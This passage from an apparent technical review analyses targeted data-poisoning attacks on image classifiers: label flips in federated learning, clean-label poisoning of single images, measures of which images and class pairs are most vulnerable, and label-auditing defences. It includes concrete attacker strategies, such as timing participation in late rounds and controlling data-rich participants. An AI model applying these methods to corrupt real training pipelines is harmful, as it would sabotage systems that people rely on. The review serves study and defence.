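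The attack was weakest on a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. When Jha and colleagues trained only its last layer on the corrupted labels, the attack succeeded 14.5% of the time with 500 changed labels and 40.2% with 1,500. This fits the earlier evidence that features learned from other data limit the damage from wrong labels. However, they computed the label changes with ResNet-32, a very different network, so it is unclear how well the pretrained features would protect against an attack designed for the transformer.

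## Simulations of shared training with malicious participants

In federated learning, the share of false labels changes from round to round because the server usually picks only a few participants to train each time. Simulations measure how much damage malicious participants can do. Some simulations also directly test whether natural confusion makes an attack easier, by comparing class pairs that a clean model often confuses to pairs that it rarely confuses.

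### Fifty participants and six class pairs

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues divided the training images of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST randomly and evenly among 50 simulated participants. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five participants, who each made one training pass through their own images. Malicious participants relabelled all their source-class images as the target class and otherwise trained normally. They didn't need to know anything about the model or other participants' data.

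To choose the class pairs, Tolpegin and colleagues first trained a model without an attack and counted how many of the 1,000 test images in each class it mistook for each of the other classes. For each dataset, they picked one pair with many such errors, one with few and one in between. They then made between 2% and 50% of the participants malicious. The table gives the loss of source-class recall in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

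| Class pair | Errors without an attack | 2% malicious | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane→bird | 16 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 48.3 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| Automobile→truck | 56 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| Dog→cat | 200 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Trouser→dress | 18 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
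| Coat→shirt | 51 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 16.0 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 37.1 | 58.9 |
| Shirt→T-shirt | 118 | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |

Recall barely changed in the eight classes outside the pair. In a separate comparison, apparently with 10% malicious participants, the changes added up to at most 0.34 points. Gains and losses could cancel out in that sum, so separate figures for each class would be stronger evidence. Recall for the target class rose by 0.25 to 3 points, probably because a model that predicts "dog" less often also mistakes fewer cats for dogs.

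The attack was therefore hard to detect from overall accuracy. With 40% malicious participants, the dog→cat attack reduced dog recall to zero, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Misclassifying every dog should have lowered overall accuracy by about 7 points, so gains in other classes, presumably mostly cats, must have offset about 3 points.

Surprisingly, dog recall fell to zero even though 60% of all dog labels were still correct. A network that memorised the pooled data would have lost only about 40% of its dog recall. The difference may arise because a malicious participant has no images labelled "dog", so every image it trains on, including its frogs and ships, lowers the dog score. Averaging the participants' parameters can then do more damage than pooling their data would.

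### Why the last rounds matter most

When malicious participants took part only in the first 75 rounds, recall recovered quickly afterwards, and the final models were about as good as unpoisoned ones, though a few CIFAR-10 runs took 50 to 100 extra rounds to reach that level. When the attack started at round 75 instead, recall fell whenever the server picked several malicious participants and rose when it picked fewer. Three or four more malicious participants than in the previous round could lower recall by 40 to 60 points, and a similar decrease in their number could restore as much.

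The final model therefore depends heavily on who takes part in the last round. With 5 malicious participants among 50, a random pick of five includes none of them about 58% of the time. Tolpegin and colleagues report the final source-class recall separately for the two cases:

| Class pair | Recall, no malicious participant in last round | Recall, at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane→bird | 82.45% | 73.90% | 8.55 points |
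| Automobile→truck | 89.40% | 77.30% | 12.10 points |
| Dog→cat | 73.10% | 57.50% | 15.60 points |
| Trouser→dress | 96.25% | 84.32% | 11.93 points |
| Coat→shirt | 89.60% | 51.50% | 38.10 points |
| Shirt→T-shirt | 73.15% | 49.80% | 23.35 points |

An attacker can exploit this by making its participants available when honest ones are not. Phones, for example, may train only while they are charging and connected to Wi-Fi. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by giving malicious participants a 60% to 90% chance of filling each place in every round after the 75th. Source-class recall could then fall by more than 20 points if at least 10% of all participants were malicious. At 4%, only two participants are malicious, so they can fill at most two of the five places in a round.

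The quick recovery also suggests that reserving the last rounds for trusted participants could work as a defence. It also means that defenders should test the exact version they plan to release, because a version saved a few rounds earlier may behave very differently.

### Does natural confusion predict the damage?

Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that an attack doesn't necessarily work better on a pair of classes that the unpoisoned model often confuses. That model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds, yet airplanes lost more recall than dogs at four of the seven levels of malicious participation.

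However, dogs had less recall to lose. The next table shows each loss as a share of the recall in runs with no malicious participant in the last round, the closest figure to clean recall that the paper gives for all six classes. These shares are approximate recalculations, not results from the paper.

| Class pair | 10% malicious | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane→bird | 12% | 17% | 59% | 89% | 86% |
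| Automobile→truck | 7% | 17% | 41% | 55% | 61% |
| Dog→cat | 11% | 35% | 68% | 95% | 95% |
| Trouser→dress | 2% | 3% | 42% | 47% | 44% |
| Coat→shirt | 18% | 33% | 32% | 41% | 66% |
| Shirt→T-shirt | 10% | 13% | 27% | 53% | 59% |

With 40% malicious participants, the dog class lost roughly 69 of its 73 points of recall, while the airplane class lost 73 of 82. Measured by the share of recall lost, dog→cat is the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 pair at every level from 20% upwards. The true share for dogs was probably 100%, since a loss of 69.2 points that leaves a recall of zero implies a clean recall of 69.2%. That would also explain why going from 40% to 50% malicious participants caused no further loss.

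After the recalculation, coats in Fashion-MNIST still lost a larger share of their recall than shirts at six of the seven levels of malicious participation, even though the clean model mistook only 51 coats for shirts, compared with 118 shirts for T-shirts. But trousers, the class with the fewest errors, were the least affected until 20% of participants were malicious.

Recall loss also differs from the pair confusion rate. If every dog image that the model stopped recognizing because of the attack was classified as a cat, the dog→cat rate with 40% malicious participants was about 89%, compared with about 75% for airplane→bird. Before the attack, the dog→cat rate was already 20%, while the airplane→bird rate was only 1.6%.

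The smaller differences are unreliable because they could come from how many runs happened to end with a malicious participant in the last round. With 10% malicious participants, one more such run in ten adds almost 4 points to the average loss for coats. For what seems to be the same setting, the paper reports average losses of both 16 and 10 points for coats, and both 10.2 and 6.3 points for airplanes.

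Comparing runs with and without a malicious participant in the last round removes most of this problem. In that comparison, natural confusion predicts the damage better. On CIFAR-10, the drop in recall was smallest for airplanes, larger for automobiles and largest for dogs, the same order as their error counts. On Fashion-MNIST, trousers again had the smallest drop, but coats had a larger drop than shirts. Across all six pairs, the rank correlation between clean errors and the drop is 0.6. Six pairs are too few to rule out chance, and each drop comes from only ten runs.

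Natural confusion may be a better guide to when the damage starts than to how large it gets. Trousers lost almost nothing with up to 20% malicious participants, then lost about 40 points at 30%. An ideal learner would show a similar jump for a class with few ambiguous images, but only once more than half of the labels were false. Random selection can cause the jump at a lower malicious share, because with 30% malicious participants about 15% of rounds have a malicious majority. Losses rose more gradually for dogs and shirts, which were more ambiguous to the model.

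The formula Shah and Ghosh derived for image generators also suggests that, for the same small contamination, very different pairs can show larger absolute changes. But the attack also needs a larger change to succeed on such pairs, so a larger change doesn't necessarily mean that it is closer to success.

### Choosing the nearest wrong class

Tolpegin and colleagues compared pairs with different source classes. Sun and colleagues instead fixed the source class and argued that an attacker should choose the target class nearest to it in the model's internal features.

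The attacker runs its own images through the current model and records the 200 numbers that the last hidden layer produces for each image. Averaging these over a class c gives a vector μ_c. The attacker then picks the target class with the smallest distance to the source class:

distance(s, c) = ‖μ_s − μ_c‖

The reasoning is that a nearby class requires only a small change to the model, and a small change is more likely to survive averaging with the honest participants' updates.

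A second version works without images of the other classes. The attacker gives its source-class images each possible wrong label in turn, computes how strongly that label would change the weights of the last layer, and picks the label with the smallest effect. For a single image with predicted probabilities p, the size of this effect is proportional to

√(‖p‖² + 1 − 2p_c)

which is smallest for the wrong class with the highest probability. This version is therefore close to the runner-up rule for choosing a wrong label. For the earlier photo with 60% for cat, 37% for dog and 3% for truck, the square root is about 0.87 for "dog" and 1.20 for "truck".

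Sun and colleagues simulated 100 participants with 500 images each. The server picked ten participants per round. The attack began after the model had stopped improving. The malicious participants scaled their updates to the typical length of honest ones, so that a server that rejects unusually long updates would accept them. The table gives the attackers' success rates, measured as pair confusion rates.

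| Dataset and malicious share | Plain flips, average over targets | Scaled updates, average over targets | Scaled updates, nearest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 19.2% | 29.2% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 39.1% | 55.0% | 65.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1% | 14.8% | 21.1% | 69.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 66.9% | 82.8% | 90.2% |
| MNIST, 1% | 8.1% | 5.1% | 38.7% |

The last two columns both use scaled updates and differ only in the choice of target. Choosing the nearest class helped most when few participants were malicious. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by a factor of 1.6 with 1% malicious participants and 1.2 with 10%.

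The exact figures warrant caution for three reasons. Sun and colleagues used only one source class per dataset, the third in each list, which is "bird" in CIFAR-10. They also report the best result within 50 rounds. With one malicious participant among 100, the server picks it about once every ten rounds, so the best result probably comes just after one of those rounds and may soon fade, as in the simulations by Tolpegin and colleagues. Finally, the clean model probably already confuses the source with the nearest class more often than with the average class, which gives the nearest class a head start.

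The CIFAR-10 models may also have differed before the attack. Accuracy on the other nine classes was about 71% in the nearest-target runs but 55% to 60% in the runs averaged over targets. For the version that needs only source-class images, this accuracy was 59% when 1% of participants were malicious and 71% when 5% were. More attackers shouldn't make a model more accurate, so the simulations probably started from models of different quality.

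A fairer comparison uses runs with similar accuracy on the other classes. With 1% malicious participants, the version that needs only source-class images reached 49.4% success at 59.0% accuracy, while scaled updates averaged over targets reached 29.2% at 59.6%. This still supports choosing a similar class. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the same version reached only 3.7% success with 1% malicious participants, less than plain flips. Sun and colleagues suggest that class distances are harder to infer for that dataset.

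The two sets of simulations are compatible. For a given source class, the most similar wrong class seems to be the best target on average. But the source class with the most natural errors isn't necessarily the easiest to attack, because source classes also differ in how securely the model recognises them and how many other classes resemble them.

### Help from classes outside the pair

Sun, Sugrim and colleagues (2024) showed in *Partner in Crime* that malicious participants can strengthen a confusion by also falsifying labels in a few classes that are neither the source nor the target. The useful classes are those whose images affect training in much the same way as source-class images. Relabelling them as the target changes the model in a similar direction to relabelling source-class images, so the model becomes more likely to misclassify source-class images as the target.

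They attacked every ordered pair of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a set of tissue images from colorectal cancer, with up to 30% malicious participants. For each setting they report the pair with the median relative improvement:

| Dataset, 30% malicious | Pair confusion rate, ordinary flips | Pair confusion rate, with help from other classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 43.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.4% | 40.6% |
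| Tissue images | 20.0% | 26.6% |

With 5% malicious participants, the gain on CIFAR-10 was much smaller, from 13.2% to 15.2%. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the ordinary and strengthened attacks.

Spreading false labels over more classes helped less when Sun, Sugrim and colleagues picked the extra classes at random. For some pairs, including dog→cat, it made the attack weaker than ordinary flips did. On the tissue images, one pair rose from 12.6% under ordinary flips to 30.9% with help from extra classes, overtaking the median pair. The researchers attribute such differences between pairs to whether the source class has several similar classes.

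A pair can therefore seem fairly safe under ordinary flips and still be vulnerable if the source class has suitable neighbours. A defender who looks only for source-class images with the target label will also miss part of the attack. Sun, Sugrim and colleagues don't explain why success varies so much between pairs. They tested every pair, but their medians and best cases don't show which pairs are easiest to attack, as the full grids for attacks on single inputs do.

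### Who holds the source-class data

The simulations by Tolpegin and colleagues gave every participant an equal share of the data, but real participants differ. One hospital may treat most of the patients with a rare disease, and one factory may produce most examples of a particular defect. If n_k is the number of source-class images that participant k holds, the share of false labels is

ρ = (sum of n_k over malicious participants) / (sum of n_k over all participants)

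Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, show how much this can differ from the share of malicious participants. They first trained a network centrally to recognise ten kinds of hand-drawn sketches, reaching 97.5% accuracy. Ten participants with uneven data then trained only its last layer for 50 rounds, all taking part in every round. Malicious participants relabelled their circles as donuts.

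| Malicious participants | Share of circles relabelled | Test circles classified as donuts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 97.62% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.64% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.68% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.48% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.92% |

Five malicious participants had no effect because they held only 296 of the 1,381 circles, whereas the three in the other run held 888. An attacker who wants a particular confusion should therefore try to control the participants with the most source-class data, and defenders can learn little about the risk by counting suspicious participants.

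These results look more like those of the ideal learner than those of a memorising network. With 21.4% of circles mislabelled, a memorising network would have mistaken about a fifth of the circles for donuts. This fits the earlier evidence that models memorise few false labels when only the last layer is trained on them. However, with 64.3% of circles mislabelled, an ideal learner with unlimited training would have misclassified nearly all clear circles, while the observed rate was 12.6%.

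Several factors may explain the smaller effect. The attack was still gaining slowly after 50 rounds, and 403 of the 500 test circles had been in the network's original, correctly labelled training data. Perifanis and Pavlidis had also given participants drawings that were difficult for the original network to classify, and false labels on unusual circles may do little to change predictions for ordinary ones.

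The experiment covers one pair of classes that look alike, with one run per setting. It is good evidence that the share of relabelled data matters more than the number of malicious participants, but it can't show where the threshold lies or how it varies between pairs.

### One-to-one attacks in 2026

Newer attacks on a single class pair change the images as well as the labels. In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to produce pictures that look like the source class but carry the target label. They tested the attack on photos of steel defects, surface textures and faults in power-line equipment, with 20 participants, 40% of them malicious from round 50 onwards.

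Across the three datasets, the poisoned models classified an average of 83.97% of source-class images as the target class. That rate was 15.57 to 30.8 percentage points higher than under three earlier attacks, including the label flips of Tolpegin and colleagues and the nearest-class method of Sun and colleagues. The abstract wrongly gives 83.97% as the improvement. Overall accuracy fell by just under 9 points on average, compared with more than 20 for the earlier attacks.

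The attack's success first rose as the generator trained for longer, then fell once its images became almost indistinguishable from real ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the attack then amounts to ordinary label flipping and conflicts directly with the honest participants, who give nearly identical images the correct label.

The success rates probably come from very few test images. In the paper's tests against defences, the rates for the power-line photos include 8.7%, 13.0% and 56.5%, which match 2, 3 and 13 out of 23. The rates for the other two datasets are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 source-class images each. If the main comparison used the same images, the 15.57-point advantage over the best earlier attack is only about twice its standard error.

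Assuming that 40% of participants are malicious is also demanding. An attacker would need to control 400,000 phones in a network of a million, but only two factories in a partnership of five. With 2% malicious participants, recall fell by no more than 1.5 points for any of the six pairs that Tolpegin and colleagues tested.

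## Sweeps over class pairs for single inputs

Some attackers care about only one input, such as a particular photo of a dog. A 90% success rate then means that nine out of ten networks trained on the poisoned data classify that photo as, say, a cat. These networks may classify every other dog as before, so on a test set with 1,000 dogs the pair confusion rate might rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

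These attacks don't readily extend to the rest of the class, because the attacker designs the poison for one exact image. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested two attacks that succeeded 92% and 88% of the time. Mirroring the attacked image from left to right cut those rates to 7% and 40%. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) tried to extend their attack from one bird to all birds, but the error rate rose by only a few percentage points.

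Sweeps over class pairs for single inputs can therefore show how much an attack's success depends on the source class, the target class and the individual input, but not which whole classes are easiest to confuse.

### A grid of every CIFAR-10 pair

The attack by Huang and colleagues uses clean-label poison from the target class, prepared on 24 substitute networks at different stages of training. For each network, the attacker simulates two training steps on data that include the altered images, then measures how close the network is to giving the attacked image the wrong label. The attacker adjusts the pixels to bring the 24 networks closer on average, and repeats this 60 times. Restarting the substitute networks from random parameters along the way keeps the poison from depending on any one of them.

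To test whether the choice of classes mattered, they attacked the first five test images of each source class with every possible target class. They trained two victim networks per image for each pair, so each cell in the resulting grid is an average over ten networks. The attack had some success on every pair. Truck was the hardest class as both source and target. Frog was the easiest source class and tied with automobile, cat, deer and horse as the easiest target.

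Single cells in this grid are imprecise. The standard error of a success rate p over n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for ten trials can be as large as 16 percentage points. It can reach 22 points if both networks always agree about an image, because the cell then contains only five independent results. Averages over a whole row or column are better, and the average for a target class is better evidence about that class than the average for a source class. The average for trucks as a source class covers 90 networks but only five photos of trucks, while the average for "truck" as a target class covers 45 different images.

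The conditions also favoured the attacker. To save computing time, the experimenters used a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images and altered 10% of those. Since the ten classes are equal in size, that is roughly all the images in the target class. Pairs that look equally vulnerable under such heavy poisoning might differ under a lighter attack.

In a separate test, Huang and colleagues kept the pair fixed at airplane→frog and attacked 20 different airplane images. Success rates varied so much that they concluded the choice of image matters more than the choice of class pair. Chance explains some of the variation, since each rate comes from only 12 or 20 networks (the paper gives both numbers) and can have a standard error of 11 to 14 points.

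Schwarzschild and colleagues instead emphasise that success depends heavily on the class pair, but their figures only weakly support this. One attack succeeded 80% of the time on airplane→frog and 92% on randomly chosen pairs. Another succeeded 83% of the time on frog→ship and 88% on random pairs. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the first difference is about 2.5 standard errors and the second only about one.

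### Forty images against forty images

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, ran a larger sweep with a different kind of attack. In semi-supervised learning, a network has labels for only a few training examples. It guesses labels for the rest and trains on its own guesses. An attacker who can add unlabelled images can exploit this by building a chain of blends between a labelled image x′ from the target class and the attacked image x:

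blend = (1 − α)x′ + αx, with α rising from 0 to 1

The attacker supplies no labels. The network first learns the correct label for x′, then gives the same label to the next blend, which looks almost identical, and so on along the chain until it reaches x.

Carlini chose 40 starting images and 40 images to attack, each set with four images per CIFAR-10 class, and trained a network on every combination. A full training run took 20 hours on a GPU, so for these 1,600 runs he halved the unlabelled data and trained for a quarter of the usual time. The poison made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data. The attack succeeded in 51% of the runs, compared with more than 80% after full training. In 160 of the combinations, both images belong to the same class, so the label the attack aims for is correct. If the 51% includes these and they all succeeded, the success rate for real errors was about 46%.

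The attacked image's true class made little difference, but the target class seemed to matter a lot. Attacks succeeded 85% of the time when the target was "bird" or "cat" and only 25% of the time when it was "horse". But each of these figures depends on just four starting images. Some starting images worked against almost any attacked image and others against hardly any, so the four horse images may have been poor choices. In the grid by Huang and colleagues, "horse" was among the five easiest target classes. The attacks differ too much for the two results to contradict each other, but the grid is a reason not to treat "horse" as a safe class.

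Some attacked images also resisted almost every attempt, while others gave way easily. Carlini looked for an explanation several times and found none.

### Images that networks learn early and late

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly explains this by linking an image's vulnerability to how consistently clean networks classify it. Its main experiments use *gradient matching*, an attack that Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Witches' Brew*. The attacker makes faint changes to images from the target class so that training on them with their correct labels moves the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the attacked image with the wrong label would.

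Geiping and colleagues had already noticed that success varied greatly with both the class pair and the image. They considered testing every combination impractical on all but the simplest datasets, so they averaged over ten random cases. Xu and colleagues measured this variation by trying to get each of the first 100 airplanes in CIFAR-10's test set misclassified as each of the other nine classes. They tried each combination on eight networks and altered 1% of the training images. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the combinations succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

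To predict which images would resist, they defined *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA). It takes M clean training runs of N epochs each and counts how often the network classifies the image x correctly at the end of an epoch:

EPA(x) = (number of correct predictions of x) / (M × N)

The CIFAR-10 measurement used 100 runs of 40 epochs, or 4,000 predictions per image. This takes a lot of training but no attack. An image that every run gets wrong for four epochs and right for the other 36 has an EPA of 0.9. EPA therefore measures how early networks learn an image as well as how reliably they classify it in the end.

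They then picked the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, and attacked each with all nine target classes on eight networks. That makes 1,000 × 9 × 8, or 72,000 attacks, again with 1% of the training data poisoned. For airplanes, the success rate was 47% on the consistently classified images and 94% on the unstable ones. Three automobiles illustrate the pattern:

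| EPA of the automobile | Success rate over 72 attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.9988 | 22% |
| 0.6775 | 90% |
| 0.0275 | 99% |

Clean networks misclassified the last automobile 97% of the time, so some of those attacks may have succeeded without the poison. But a network assigns an image only one class, and an attack counted as a success only if that was the chosen target class, so at most one in nine trials could have succeeded this way. Excluding that many successful trials for the unstable airplanes would lower their success rate only from 94% to 93%.

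A second experiment deals with this objection more directly. Xu and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-100, froze its features and trained only a last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. They attacked only images that all the clean runs had classified correctly at the end of training. One attack succeeded on 1.2% of the high-EPA images and 28.4% of the low-EPA ones, and a stronger attack on 49.8% and 94.7%. (For this experiment, they computed EPA from the network's confidence instead of its predictions.)

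EPA predicts attack success much less well for images between the extremes. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.14, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. With the stronger attack from the second experiment, the correlation was −0.51, or 26% of the variation. The contrast between 47% and 94% comes from the top and bottom 5% of a class, so it is a poor guide to a typical airplane.

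The difference in attack success between stable and unstable images also depends on how much data the attacker can alter. With 1% of the training data altered, attacks on dogs succeeded 96% of the time for high-EPA images and 99% for low-EPA ones. With 0.1%, or 50 images, altered, the rates were 26% and 66%. More poison doesn't always overcome an image's resistance, though. In a test on ten high-EPA images, raising the altered share from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%.

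### Measuring the distance to a particular target class

EPA gives one number per image, so it can't show which wrong class is easiest to reach. Xu and colleagues add two measures that can. Both measure what it would take to make a clean network with parameters w give the image x the target label t.

The *poisoning distance* δ is the size of the smallest single training step that does this:

δ = the smallest η > 0 for which a network with parameters w − ηg predicts t for x

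Here g is the gradient of the loss on x with the false label t, so training on that label would first move the parameters in the direction −g. To find δ, a program doubles the step until the prediction changes, then locates the threshold by bisection. Computing δ for all nine target classes of one image takes 1.3 seconds per clean network and needs no training data. The reported values are averages over eight clean networks.

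For the photo that the network classifies as 60% cat, 37% dog and 3% truck, δ is nearly five times as large for "truck" as for "dog" if only the last layer changes. So δ tends to be smaller for classes to which the network already gives a higher probability. The nearest-class rule for choosing a target in federated learning also tends to favour these classes.

The *budget lower bound* τ estimates how much poison it takes to reach the altered parameters. It comes from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. Training can settle at parameters w′ only if the average gradient there is zero. If the attacker adds poison amounting to ε times the clean data, the clean and poison gradients have to cancel:

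g_clean(w′) + ε g_poison(w′) = 0

Let W be the last layer's weights at w′, and let G be the part of the clean gradient that belongs to them. If the inner product ⟨W, G⟩ is positive, training on the clean data would shrink W. Poison examples can counteract this, but Lu and colleagues prove that the effect of each one has a limit, which depends only on the number of classes K. The attacker therefore needs

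ε ≥ τ = max{⟨W, G⟩ / 𝒲((K − 1)/e), 0}

where e is about 2.718 and 𝒲 is the Lambert function, which gives the number u for which u × exp(u) equals its input. The denominator is about 0.28 for two classes and 1.10 for ten. In a small example with logistic regression, their attack reduced accuracy from 100% to zero once the amount of poison reached the threshold, but not below it.

For neural networks, the condition is necessary but may not be sufficient, so an attack can fail even with far more poison than τ. The bound also applies only to one set of parameters. Xu and colleagues calculate it for the network that results from the single step of size δ, but an attacker would be satisfied with any network that misclassifies the image, and some of these may take less poison to reach. For a single-input attack, τ is therefore a way to rank target classes and not a guaranteed minimum. (The paper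 prints the denominator as 𝒲(c − 1/e), with c for the number of classes. For ten classes this would be 1.72 instead of 1.10, which would change every τ by the same factor and leave the ranking as it is.)

According to the bound, misclassifying a single input takes much less poison than lowering overall accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 network that had lost 22 points of overall accuracy, Lu and colleagues calculated a τ (the ratio of poisoned to clean data) of 1.29 with the two-class denominator. With the ten-class denominator, τ is about 0.33, so the attacker would have to add about a third as much poison as there is clean data. The average τ for misclassifying one image is between 0.0004 and 0.0034, or roughly 20 to 170 poisoned images for a training set of 50,000.

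### Results by source and target class

For each source class, Xu and colleagues report the target classes with the lowest and highest success rates, averaged over the high- and low-EPA images. Each cell below lists the value for the hardest target, then the value for the easiest.

| Source class | Success rate | Poisoning distance δ | Budget bound τ, as % of clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.57, 0.74 | 0.119, 0.105 | 0.237, 0.190 |
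| Automobile | 0.83, 0.90 | 0.124, 0.112 | 0.171, 0.097 |
| Bird | 0.60, 0.84 | 0.114, 0.097 | 0.237, 0.140 |
| Cat | 0.92, 0.99 | 0.093, 0.095 | 0.049, 0.043 |
| Deer | 0.86, 0.99 | 0.123, 0.092 | 0.221, 0.117 |
| Dog | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.115, 0.102 | 0.095, 0.246 |
| Frog | 0.83, 0.98 | 0.137, 0.112 | 0.197, 0.158 |
| Horse | 0.69, 0.87 | 0.106, 0.137 | 0.081, 0.123 |
| Ship | 0.67, 0.93 | 0.119, 0.085 | 0.336, 0.232 |
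| Truck | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.125, 0.106 | 0.130, 0.058 |

These figures leave out 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and target class, because a clean model already put the image in the target class. One clean model could rule out at most 1,000 combinations, one for each image, so the experimenters must have checked more than one. Including these combinations would have counted errors that occur without poisoning as successful attacks, and made the class pairs that networks already confuse most often look easier to poison than they are.

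A useful measure should be larger for the harder target. The poisoning distance and the budget bound each meet this test for eight of the ten source classes. The distance fails for cats and horses, and the bound fails for dogs and horses. Guessing would get at least eight right about 5% of the time, so ten comparisons are only modest evidence for either measure. The failures on cats and dogs matter less because attacks on those classes almost always succeeded, which left little difference to predict. The failure on horses is more serious because success ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 and both measures ranked the targets in the wrong order.

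The definition of δ may be part of the problem. It measures only the step size, but the parameters move a distance equal to the step size times the gradient's norm. A large gradient can therefore make a distant target class look close.

### Ambiguous images and ambiguous pairs

The results for airplanes suggest that an image's instability can matter more than the class pair. Changing the target class from the hardest to the easiest raised the average success rate by 17 points, while moving from the most stable to the least stable images raised it by 47. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the image's role, because the experimenters chose images from both extremes. But the test on the first 100 airplanes, which weren't chosen based on EPA, also had many combinations that always succeeded and many that usually failed.

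The source class still matters. Attacks on cat and dog images had the highest success rates even for their hardest target classes, which Xu and colleagues link to the clean network's relatively low accuracy on those images (83% for cats and 86% for dogs). This fits the idea that natural confusion helps an attacker, at least for single inputs. Comparisons of whole classes, like the six pairs in the federated simulations by Tolpegin and colleagues, may give a less clear answer because a network's accuracy on a class doesn't determine how stable each image in it is.

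A network's final confidence is a poor guide to this instability. For airplane→bird, Xu and colleagues compared very stable images with somewhat less stable ones that the finished network also classified with high confidence:

| Airplanes | Final confidence in "airplane" | EPA | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 0.9985 | 0.9955 | 47% |
| Lower EPA | 0.9999 | 0.9249 | 91% |

The second group had slightly higher confidence but was almost twice as easy to poison. An EPA of 0.925 corresponds to errors in about three of 40 epochs, so networks probably learned these images a little late and then classified them correctly. The experiment included only lower-EPA images with a confidence above 0.98, so it doesn't show that confidence is useless in general. But a defender who checks only the finished model could easily assume such images are safe.

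EPA measures how ambiguous an image is to the model rather than to people. Some low-EPA images may be mislabelled rather than ambiguous. Guo estimates that about eight test images per CIFAR-10 class have the wrong label, and these images get an EPA near zero when networks classify them correctly. Most of them could be among the 50 least stable images in their class. Comparing the human votes in CIFAR-10H with EPA and attack success would show how much of the vulnerability comes from ambiguity that people also see.

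The link between instability and vulnerability also failed on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. In a small test with one source class, two target classes and 0.05% of the training data poisoned, gradient matching worked worst on the images with the lowest EPA:

| Images | Success rate, first target class | Success rate, second target class |
|---|---|---|
| Highest EPA | 66% | 78% |
| Middle EPA | 84% | 94% |
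| Lowest EPA | 25% | 53% |

Xu and colleagues blame underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images and predictions fluctuate too much during training to be informative. They also computed EPA from eight training runs instead of 100. The number of classes may be another reason. With 200 classes, the model's prediction for an unstable image could switch among dozens of wrong classes without ever coming close to the attacker's target class. If so, the class pair would matter more in datasets with many classes, and a measure that depends on the target class, such as δ, would be a better guide than EPA.

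## Auditing labels and limiting their influence

The attacks described so far all depend on corrupted training examples. A defender can try to remove those examples before training, or choose a training method that limits how much a few of them can affect the model. Removing them usually makes the model more accurate, but the defender can't be sure of finding enough of them. Some training methods guarantee a limit on their effect, but only for a limited number of changed labels, and these methods make the model less accurate.

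### Estimating which labels are wrong

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a standard method for finding wrong labels without any trusted data. It estimates how many examples with each given label really belong to each class:

1. Divide the training data into four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict class probabilities for the fourth. Repeat this until every example has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.
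2. For each class j, calculate a threshold t_j, which is the average predicted probability of j among the examples labelled j.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the likely true class. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the example out.
4. Count the examples in a table, with given labels as rows and likely true classes as columns.
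5. Scale up each row to the number of examples with that label, to make up for the ones left out in step 3.
6. Remove the examples that lie off the diagonal and train the final model on the rest.

If the thresholds are 0.65 for dog and 0.75 for cat, a photo labelled "cat" that gets a probability of 0.70 for dog and 0.25 for cat counts as a dog labelled "cat". Separate thresholds help because models tend to be more confident about some classes than others. Dividing each column of the scaled table by its total gives an estimate of the flip matrix, with rows and columns swapped.

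In one test, Northcutt and colleagues flipped 20% of CIFAR-10's training labels, unevenly across the classes. The method found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Removing the flagged examples raised accuracy from about 78% to 91%. A targeted attack usually changes far fewer labels, so a larger share of the flagged labels would probably be correct. Northcutt and colleagues also checked 500 flagged ImageNet photos by hand and found a problem with 58% of them, including photos that fit several classes.

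### Comparing the two directions of a pair

Honest labeling mistakes also concentrate in similar classes, so a long list of doubtful labels doesn't show whether anyone attacked the data. But honest confusion between two classes often runs about equally in both directions, while a useful attack on one class pair produces more wrong labels in one direction than the other.

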